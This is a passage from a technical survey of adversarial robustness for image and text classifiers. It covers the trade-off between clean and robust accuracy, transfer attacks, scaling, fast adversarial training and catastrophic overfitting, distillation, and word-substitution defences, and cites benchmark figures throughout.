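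An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the centre of each weak feature from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y. Their average is now wrong 99.9% of the time, although no single feature has changed by a noticeable amount. The strong feature keeps its sign. A classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so robustness costs it almost five points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the conflict on such data. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − d has robust accuracy of at most

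d · p / (1 − p)

At p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the same effect in photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label on ordinary images but a change within the budget can make it indicate the wrong class. To test for such features, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, every altered image still showed its original object, so almost all the new labels looked wrong. A second network trained only on these images nevertheless classified 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary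 images of the chosen class.

The experiment supports the explanation, but it doesn't prove that photographs have the same unavoidable conflict as the artificial data. People can still recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 images after most adversarial changes, so robust features that predict the label well exist. Today's models may lose accuracy partly because these features are hard to learn from limited data.

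The table shows the size of the loss in practice, using *VanillaBench* figures from Bunzel. All figures are averages, in per cent or percentage points. The last column uses only models for which an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture has a published accuracy.

| Test | Models | Clean | Robust | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
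| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The CIFAR-100 gap is the least certain, because only 10 of the 38 models have an exact match. For the rest, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network. The gaps may also be underestimates. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR models trained on extra data, which can raise clean accuracy, and the ordinary ImageNet networks used older training recipes, although better ones exist.

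The average clean accuracy of new defended ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Network designs also improved over those years, so better adversarial training accounts for only part of the rise.

### Attacks that transfer between robust models

If adversarially trained networks rely on a smaller set of robust features, they should resemble one another more than ordinary networks do, and an attack on one should work better on the others. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found this pattern on ImageNet. They made adversarial examples on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attacker could see the small network's weights but could not query the larger one. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

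| Network used to make the examples | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Switching to a defended source network cut accuracy on the same defended targets from 48.1% to 13.2%. The effect appeared both within and between the two main network types, convolutional networks and transformers. It was strongest between convolutional networks, where accuracy fell to 9.0%.

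The budget was 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, so the absolute figures overstate the danger from smaller changes. Awad and colleagues also trained every defended network with free adversarial training, a variant described below that needs less compute, and stronger training might give different results. Still, testing a defence only with attacks transferred from ordinary networks could make it look far safer than it is, and attackers can download robust networks as easily as evaluators can.

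### How far scale can go

The best results on CIFAR-10 come from large networks trained on huge numbers of synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the loss under attack depends on the number of network parameters N and training images D, and fitted a formula of the kind that researchers use to plan language models:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

A, B, a and b are positive constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. In the formula, poor synthetic images raise both B and E. When the images are good, the most efficient use of extra compute is to increase N and D at roughly the same rate.

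A WideResNet-94-16 reached 73.71% robust accuracy, up from the previous record of 71.07%, and 93.68% clean accuracy. It trained on 500 million samples, including repeats, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. MeanSparse, which alters the features inside the network, has since raised robust accuracy for this architecture to 75.28%.

A smaller network from the same project may be more useful to operators who want to limit inference compute. It has 79 million parameters and reached 71.59% robust accuracy, using the same training compute as an earlier leading network that had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%. It also needs less than a third of the earlier network's computation per image. Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted that the earlier network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They also estimate that developers can halve the size of the most compute-efficient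 network and keep the same loss by using about 10% more training compute, which is worthwhile for a classifier that will process many images.

However, the fitted formula predicts that scale alone will not solve the problem, because robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than the best network used. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

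Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network and judged 727 invalid, meaning that the image no longer clearly showed its labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced something that looked like a different class. On 32×32-pixel images, an attack sometimes changes the content even within the 8/255 budget, which is meant to prevent this. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

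If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full test would average 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. This gives the prediction some support, but three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack had searched for changes that fool the network rather than people.

Pan and Yao also warn that some of the hundreds of millions of synthetic images used to set these records may closely resemble test images, which would make the measured robustness too high. Their own benchmark bans additional data for this reason.

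Ordinary training on more data is a poor substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered attack success by 3.2% on average, and a network ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. The tests covered random noise, hidden image regions, corruptions and changes of style. None of them used the network's gradient, so the models' accuracy would probably be much lower under PGD than in these tests.

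A newer approach trains without adversarial examples. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. The network starts from a random internal state on every run, so it was tested with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, and its score isn't directly comparable with the 73.71% or 75.28% above. Even this paper attributes the strongest established results to adversarial training and to cleaning the input at inference.

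### Free and single-step training

Most developers cannot spend nine times the usual compute on training. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the cost by using each backward pass twice. The pass produces a gradient for the pixels, which improves the attack, and a gradient for the weights, which improves the network:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) )

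θ ← θ − η · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and clipping keeps δ within the budget. Training uses the same batch several times in a row, and δ carries over from one repeat to the next. If each batch is used eight times, the developer can make an eighth as many passes through the dataset, which keeps total compute close to that of ordinary training. The attack is weaker because the weights change after each of its steps. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, free training took 1,979 seconds on CIFAR-10 and reached 44.3% robust accuracy, while PGD training with averaged weights took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.5%.

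Single-step training uses FGSM in place of PGD. Each update needs two forward and two backward passes, about twice the computation of ordinary training. It works well at first, but the network can later lose all its robustness within a single epoch.

### Catastrophic overfitting

This sudden loss is called catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues tested an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 85.2% on clean images and 86.0% under FGSM, but 0% under AutoAttack. Developers can't detect the problem from the training loss, because the network still resists FGSM.

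Teymourian and colleagues trace the failure to the fixed length of the FGSM step. Every altered image lies the same distance from its original, so the network can learn to keep the loss low at that distance even though the loss is higher at shorter distances. When they tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths, accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the errors that FGSM misses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a related explanation, comparing the training perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that the network learns to recognise instead of the object.

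Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Under the same attack, the accuracy of the running average of the weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

Pan then evaluated networks at points on a straight line between the averaged weights w̄ and the collapsed weights w:

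w(s) = w̄ + s · (w − w̄), with s from 0 to 1

Along this line, the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so training has almost no gradient to pull the weights back. The collapse also produces gradient masking. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under a weak three-step PGD attack, while the ten-step attack broke the network.

The simplest remedy starts FGSM at a random point within the perturbation budget. N-FGSM starts from noise that can exceed the budget and does not clip the perturbation. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, which keeps the loss closer to linear. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. LIET removes label information from attack generation.

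The table gives results from Pan and Yao's benchmark, which uses a ResNet-18 and the same training settings for every method. Accuracy is in per cent, robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at 8/255, and the times are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Seconds | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 | 26.90 |
| Free training | 75.20 | 44.34 | 1,979 | 21.76 |
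| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 | 16.62 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 | 21.42 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 | 24.86 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 | 25.37 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 | 14.41 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 26.64 |

LIET comes within half a point of PGD on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in just over a third of the training time. NuAT does equally well on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

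Training with plain FGSM gives 37.3% robust accuracy in this benchmark but 0% in tests by Teymourian and colleagues. The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on a validation set, so it probably selects one from before robust accuracy collapsed. FGSM with a random start is also unreliable. In the same tests, it gave 42.5% robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18 but 0% on the larger WideResNet-28.

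SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts the length of the step during training. Let g be the pixel gradient at the random starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after the step. Training already computes both gradients, apart from extending one backward pass to the pixels. SORA tracks a running average v of the ratio

(p · g′) / ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the loss rises in a straight line, the gradient doesn't change and the ratio is 1. If the loss bends over, the ratio falls, and it becomes negative once the step has passed the peak. The longest step for the next batch is

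α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) )

or simply α_max if v is 1 or more. With the paper's settings, α₀ is 0.02 and α_max is 16/255, or about 0.063. At v = 0.9 the formula gives 0.2, so the maximum applies. At v = 0.5 it gives 0.04, or about 10/255, and at v = 0 only 5/255. Each pixel value then moves by its own random share of α*, which prevents the network from preparing for one fixed distance.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout and had no advantage in robustness. Its robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18 was 43.8%, compared with 44.0% for N-FGSM and 45.9% for NuAT. SORA did better than N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue, reaching 35.5% compared with 1.9%.

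That difference arose partly because every method had to keep the same settings on all datasets. With a shorter step, N-FGSM reached 37.1% accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD, compared with about 45.6% for SORA. But the same setting lowered N-FGSM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. SORA's main advantage is that it needs less tuning, since tuning can use up the compute that a fast method saves.

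Pan's remedy relies on the finding that the averaged weights stay robust. After each pass through the data, a guard measures accuracy under PGD on a validation set. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best, the guard replaces the current weights with their running average. The threshold lies between the largest drop in healthy runs (6.5 points) and the smallest at the start of a collapse (9.6 points). In one run that was heading for collapse, final robust accuracy was 50.6% with a threshold of eight. With a threshold of ten, it was 7.9%, because the guard replaced the weights one pass too late, when the average had also deteriorated.

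Pan combined the guard with a training loss that keeps the outputs for clean and altered images close together. This combination reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, in about half the time that PGD training takes. These figures are weaker evidence for the guard than they appear, because it acted in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none on CIFAR-100, where the improvement came from the loss. Four runs without a collapse are also statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The guard does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

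### Robust teachers and pretrained encoders

Developers can also reuse robustness that somebody else has already paid for. In robust distillation, a large adversarially trained network acts as the teacher of a smaller one. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained the student S to match the teacher T with a loss of roughly this form:

(1 − a) · L(S(x), y) + a · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) )

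x′ is an adversarial example made against the student, and a sets how much weight the teacher's predictions get. The student is trained to give the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The defensive distillation that Carlini and Wagner broke did not include this objective, since neither of its networks was trained on adversarial examples.

The student networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained were more robust than networks of the same architecture that went through adversarial training without a teacher. Some students also acquired much of the teacher's robustness from clean images alone, which avoids the compute needed to generate adversarial examples. Distillation with adversarial examples doesn't reduce training compute, because every update still needs an attack and adds a pass through the teacher. It saves compute at inference by making a small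 network more robust.

Another approach is to make a general-purpose image encoder robust once, then use it for many tasks. CLIP, a widely used example, turns images and captions into vectors, placing each image near the captions that describe it. It can classify an image by finding the nearest class name. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, point out that weaknesses in such an encoder carry over to every system built on it. Repairing the encoder can therefore help all of those systems.

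Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024, called FARE. It continues training the encoder φ, starting from the original version φ₀, with the objective

min over φ of E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

The new encoder is trained to map every altered image close to the vector the original encoder gave the clean image. This training requires no labels. Because the vectors for clean images also stay close to the old ones, developers can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. It runs at the same speed as the original.

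Such light fine-tuning protects less than full adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested a vision-language model with a FARE encoder and found that extra computation at inference did little to improve its robustness unless the attacked images were close to the model's training data.

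## Adversarial training on text

Adversarial training on images can find a damaging version of each input in about ten gradient steps, but on text it has to search over combinations of whole words. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight substitutes, each position has nine options, counting the original word, and there are 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible sentences. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) puts the average number of possible versions of an IMDB film review at 6¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁸⁴.

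Even a greedy search such as TextFooler's takes too many queries to repeat at every training update. Picking substitutes at random is fast but misses the ones that are hardest for the classifier. Dong and colleagues tested classifiers with the Genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most damaging ones. On IMDB, accuracy under this attack was 46 points lower after training on random combinations of substitutes than after training on combinations chosen by gradient.

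### Searching once, before training

Adversarial data augmentation runs the word search only once:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Run an attack such as TextFooler on the training texts.
3. Add the altered texts to the training set with their original labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set.

Adversarial training doesn't change the classifier's architecture, so inference takes no extra compute. Most of the training compute goes to searching for adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), TextFooler needed about 87 queries per sentence to attack BERT on SST-2. At that rate, attacking the 6,920 training sentences would take about 600,000 forward passes, while four epochs of ordinary training take fewer than 28,000 forward and backward passes.

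A classifier trained on adversarial examples generated against an earlier classifier mostly learns to resist the attack that produced them. Raina and colleagues augmented the Rotten Tomatoes reviews with examples from DeepWordBug, which edits characters. DeBERTa's accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but under TextFooler it rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%. When Wang and colleagues added adversarial examples to SST-2, enlarging it to between two and five times its original size, the gain in robustness levelled off at around four times.

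An attack designed for training can produce better training examples. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) trained BERT on word substitutions from one such attack, A2T. On IMDB, the new model correctly classified 94.0% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT, but on a dataset of shorter film reviews it managed only 57.6%. These figures probably overstate the new model's robustness, because TextFooler chose the examples to fool the ordinary model, not the new one.

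### Perturbing the embeddings

The search is much faster if the attacker may move a word's embedding to any nearby point, even one that matches no word. Let X be the matrix of embeddings for a text, with one row per token, and δ a matrix of changes to it. Training then solves the same min-max problem as on images, with X + δ in place of the altered image and the budget ε limiting ‖δ‖, the total length of the change across all tokens. PGD on text works as it does on images, except that it divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. The weights are updated using only their gradient at the final point of the search.

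FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", also uses the weight gradients from the points along the way. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, take them from the backward passes that the attack already needs, as free adversarial training does. For one batch, the algorithm is:

1. Start with a small random δ and set the gradient total G to zero.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on X + δ, which gives gradients for both the weights and the embeddings.
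3. Add a share of the weight gradient to the total: G ← G + (1/K) · ∇θL(θ, X + δ, y)
4. Use the embedding gradient g to move the perturbation: δ ← Π[ δ + α · g / ‖g‖ ]
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K passes are complete.
6. Update the weights once: θ ← θ − τ · G, where τ is the learning rate.

With K = 3, the update averages three gradients, taken at the random start, after one attack step and after two, as if the batch were three times larger. Unlike free adversarial training, FreeLB keeps the weights fixed during the search. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would still change the network between passes, so Zhu and colleagues recommend switching off the same parts in all K passes.

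TAVAT adapts this algorithm to the fact that words recur. A pixel position has no fixed meaning across images, but "terrible" means much the same in many reviews. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, store a perturbation for every token in the vocabulary and use it as the starting point the next time the token appears. They also limit each token separately, scaling its perturbation ηᵢ by

nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / maxⱼ ‖ηⱼ‖

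If the largest perturbation in a sentence has length 0.4 and another has length 0.1, their scales are 1 and 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that affect the loss most.

Li and Qiu say TAVAT adds no overhead to earlier embedding methods. But in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, which trained RoBERTa on SST-2, TAVAT took 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, FreeLB 2.6 times and PGD 6.3 times. Developers discard the perturbations after training, so the classifier reads ordinary embeddings and runs at its usual speed.

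The weakness of all three methods is that the perturbed embeddings usually match no real word. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes their attacker strictly stronger than one who has to use words. That is true only if the perturbation budget ε is large enough to reach the embeddings of the words a real attacker would substitute, because training never covers synonyms further away than ε.

### Staying between real synonyms

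ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, searches the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, which consists of all weighted averages of their embeddings. This is the smallest convex region that contains every allowed substitute. The perturbed embedding of word i is

v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · v(sᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the j-th entry in the word's synonym list, which includes the word itself, and v(sᵢⱼ) is that entry's embedding. The attack updates u using gradients. The second formula keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so the result stays in the hull without clipping.

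An equal mix of "film" and "movie" is still not a word. ASCC therefore penalises the entropy of the weights,

H(wᵢ) = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ

which is 0.69 for an equal mix of two words and zero when one word has all the weight. Without this penalty, the accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB under the PWWS synonym attack fell from 75.7% to 61.6%. After ten steps of this search, training penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and the perturbed text, as TRADES does on images.

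The robustness of an LSTM on IMDB depended heavily on the shape of the region searched during training. Its accuracy under the Genetic attack was 1.0% with no defence, 20.1% after training with a ball around each embedding, and 79.0% with ASCC. Training with a box around the synonyms, which interval-bound methods use to prove robustness, gave 64.7%.

ASCC also trains the embeddings themselves, moving a word and its synonyms closer together, and other developers can reuse these embeddings. Dong and colleagues froze them and trained an LSTM on top in the ordinary way. The LSTM had 73.4% accuracy under the Genetic attack, compared with 7.9% using standard embeddings, but its clean accuracy was 84.1% instead of 88.5%.

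ASCC needs only the ordinary embeddings at inference. Hoang and colleagues measured it as 20% slower than undefended BERT, but they also write that adversarial training adds no inference overhead. The slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) starts from random mixtures in the hull and then moves them using the gradient. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) also includes synonyms of synonyms during training. Leaving out synonyms of synonyms lowered accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack by 45.0 points.

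As published, DNE adds computation at inference because it averages the predictions for 16 random mixtures of each text. But most of its benefit comes from training. Using one mixture instead of 16, which takes a single forward pass, lowered accuracy on IMDB from 81.4% to 79.6% under PWWS and from 75.4% to 66.0% under the Genetic attack, which left undefended classifiers with at most 2.0%.

Both ASCC and DNE need a synonym list before training. In these experiments, Dong and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues each used the same source of synonyms for the defence and the attack, but a real attacker can use a different one.

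### The TextDefender benchmark

Early papers tested their defences under different attacks and limits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the TextDefender benchmark to compare defences on BERT under one set of rules. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article or 10% in an IMDB review, with up to 50 substitutes per word and a capped number of queries. Defences could not use the attacker's synonym list.

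The table gives accuracy in per cent, and accuracy under attack was measured on 1,000 test texts. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a language model instead of a synonym list.

| Training | AG News clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
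| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |

Augmentation did well on AG News, but it used advance knowledge of the attack. It helped less on IMDB, where reviews average 208 words, compared with 44 for AG News texts, and a fixed set of examples covers a much smaller share of the possible combinations. DNE's figures include averaging over 100 copies of each AG News text and 16 of each IMDB review.

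FreeLB++ is the benchmark's own variant of FreeLB. It drops the limit ε on perturbation size, which earlier work often set as low as 0.01, and takes 30 attack steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Each step has length α, so the number of steps still limits the perturbation's size. Raising ε from 0.01 to 1 also helped PGD, increasing its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 21.8% to 45.2%. This supports the view that the usual limit is too small for perturbations to reach real substitute words.

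Training with 30 steps requires 30 forward and backward passes for each update. FreeLB++ also did slightly worse than FreeLB under BERT-Attack on AG News. The benchmark predates the temperature calibration that Raina and colleagues recommend, so some of the gain under TextFooler could come from overconfident predictions.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the synonym list matters. When the defences used the attacker's list, DNE had 44.9% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News and ASCC had 39.0%. With a different list, their accuracy fell to 28.7% and 28.2%, so DNE lost almost two thirds of its gain over ordinary training and ASCC lost more than half. The different list came from ordinary GloVe embeddings, in which opposites can be close together, while the attacker used embeddings corrected for this. The test may be somewhat harsh, because a developer could use the corrected embeddings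 too.

### Later tests

More recent experiments found smaller gains. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes and measured 19.5% accuracy under TextFooler with FreeLB and 15.1% with ASCC, compared with 17.8% after ordinary training. Wang and colleagues tested BERT on the full test sets of six tasks, including film reviews, customer reviews and paraphrase detection, with the attacks at their default settings. These are the averages of their results, in per cent:

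| Training | Clean | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 10.7 |
| PGD | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| FreeLB | 90.5 | 19.0 |
| TAVAT | 89.3 | 22.3 |
| DNE | 84.8 | 21.6 |

In these tests, adversarial training roughly doubles accuracy under attack on average, but nearly four in five texts are still misclassified. Results vary widely between tasks. TAVAT raised accuracy from 25.3% to 50.3% on sentences labelled as subjective or objective, but only from 5.4% to 11.8% on film reviews. PuRE, which changes the network's features and needs no adversarial examples, did better than all of these methods on most of the tasks.

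Results can differ even when papers follow the same rules. Hoang and colleagues adopted the TextDefender limits and measured 36.8% accuracy for undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 19.1%. FreeLB improved accuracy by similar amounts in both tests, 13.1 points (to 49.9%) in the later one and 12.5 points in the original benchmark. Gains within one experiment are therefore more informative than absolute accuracies compared across papers.

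Hoang and colleagues also added AdvFooler's random noise to a network trained with FreeLB. On AG News, the combination reached 63.2%, compared with about 50% for either defence alone. On IMDB it reached 50.3%, barely more than the 49.1% from noise alone.

### Why clean accuracy barely falls

Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of image models on CIFAR-10 by 7.6 points on average. But in both tables above, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT change BERT's clean accuracy by about one point at most, and often raise it. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's score from 78.3 to 79.4, and TAVAT raised it to 80.9.

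Zhu and colleagues suggest that a network whose predictions stay stable around each training text will also do better on new texts. Stability cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial training on images also enforces it and still lowers clean accuracy.

A shortage of labelled text may explain part of the difference. A large pretrained network can easily memorise a small training set, and perturbing the embeddings makes this harder. Li and Qiu's results fit this explanation. TAVAT raised accuracy by 3.9 points on a paraphrase task with 3,700 training pairs, but by only 0.7 points on a similar task with 364,000. Dong and colleagues' LSTM, which was not a pretrained language model, lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy when trained with ball-shaped perturbations, but they had chosen its settings for the best robustness rather than clean accuracy.

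The kind of perturbation probably matters too. A classifier may lose little useful information by ignoring changes that match no real word, but it can lose more by ignoring the difference between real synonyms, such as "funny" and "laughable". With ASCC, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, a larger loss than the average on CIFAR-10. Text classifiers can therefore face a similar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when training covers the substitutions that attackers use.

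### Large language models as classifiers

The experiments above mainly used versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with fewer than 200 million parameters, so they do not show that adversarial training helps the large language models now used as classifiers. On BGE-M3, an encoder with 567 million parameters, Wang and Lin found that adversarial training had almost no effect on SST-2. Accuracy under TextFooler was 6.6% with ordinary training and 6.4% to 6.7% with PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT. Wang and Lin left out generative models because Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B, both now far behind current models, had lower clean accuracy than the encoders.

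Generative models are not robust by default. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 as a classifier for SST-2. Its accuracy was 93.5% on clean text but only 5.7% under TextFooler, slightly below BERT's 6.3%. They compared it with a version that used PuRE, but not with an adversarially trained one.

Developers who use a model only through a hosted service cannot compute gradients with respect to its embeddings, so they cannot use PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT or ASCC. They can still add adversarial sentences to the training data if the service allows fine-tuning.

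## Softer training targets

Adversarial training is slow because every update includes a search for adversarial inputs. Some faster defences change only the loss, mostly to discourage near-certain predictions during training, so an update still takes one forward and one backward pass. Wang and Lin found that such methods took 1.0 to 1.3 times as long to train as ordinary training. The deployed classifier performs the same operations as an undefended one.

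### Four ways to change the loss

**Label smoothing.** Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the correct class and 0% for the others. The loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit pulls further ahead, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. Label smoothing spreads a share α of the target evenly over all K classes:

yᵢ′ = (1 − α) · yᵢ + α/K

With two classes and α = 0.1, the target is 95% for the correct class and 5% for the other. The loss is lowest when the classifier predicts these probabilities, which takes a logit lead of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Doubling the lead to about 6 raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.30, whereas with ordinary labels it would lower the loss from 0.05 to 0.002.

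Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the smoothed loss in terms of the correct class's lead Mᵢ over each wrong class i:

L = (α/K) · Σᵢ Mᵢ + log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Mᵢ))

As the leads grow, the first term rises and the second, which is the ordinary loss, falls, so training balances the two. On CIFAR-10, logits ranged from about −5 to 15 with ordinary labels and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9.

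**Adversarial label smoothing.** *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) proposed giving the whole share α to the class with the lowest current predicted probability and 1 − α to the correct class. With two classes, this is the same as ordinary smoothing at 2α whenever the prediction is correct, so the two methods differ mainly on tasks with more classes.

**Flooding.** This method keeps the ordinary labels but holds the loss near a floor b:

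L′ = |L − b| + b

With b = 0.1, a batch with a loss of 0.3 trains as usual. A batch with a loss of 0.04 gets L′ = 0.16 and its gradient changes sign, so the update pushes the loss up towards 0.1. Flooding-X applies the idea to text classifiers. Like label smoothing, it is meant to prevent overconfidence, since a classifier can reach a loss near zero only by assigning nearly all the probability to the correct label for every training text.

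**High training temperature.** The developer trains one network at a high temperature T and deploys it at T = 1, as in defensive distillation but without soft labels or a second network. At T = 10, a two-class network's logits must differ by 29.4 for it to reach 95% confidence in training, ten times the gap needed at T = 1. Raina and colleagues suggest that the method helps because an attack must then change the logits by more to flip the label.

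### Why the size of the lead is not enough

Label smoothing shrinks the leads and a high training temperature enlarges them, yet their proponents credit both with making classifiers more robust. What matters to an attacker is how large the lead is compared with how quickly a change to the input can reduce it. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, express this as an estimate of the smallest ℓ∞ change that moves an image from its class y to another class j:

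ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The numerator is the lead, and the denominator is the sum of how strongly each pixel value affects the lead. The formula treats the logits as linear functions of the image, which works reasonably well for small changes. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 55.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, and the measured accuracy was 56.2%.

Suppose the lead is 4 and the denominator is 100, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attacker needs a change of 0.04, or about 10/255. If smoothing cuts the lead to 1, the network becomes more robust only if the denominator falls below 25. Multiplying every logit by ten also multiplies the lead and the denominator by ten, so the required change stays at 0.04.

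Raina and colleagues' explanation is incomplete because larger logits alone cannot protect a classifier. Any real benefit must come from something else that high-temperature training changes. They also mention a flatter loss as a possible cause, and leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

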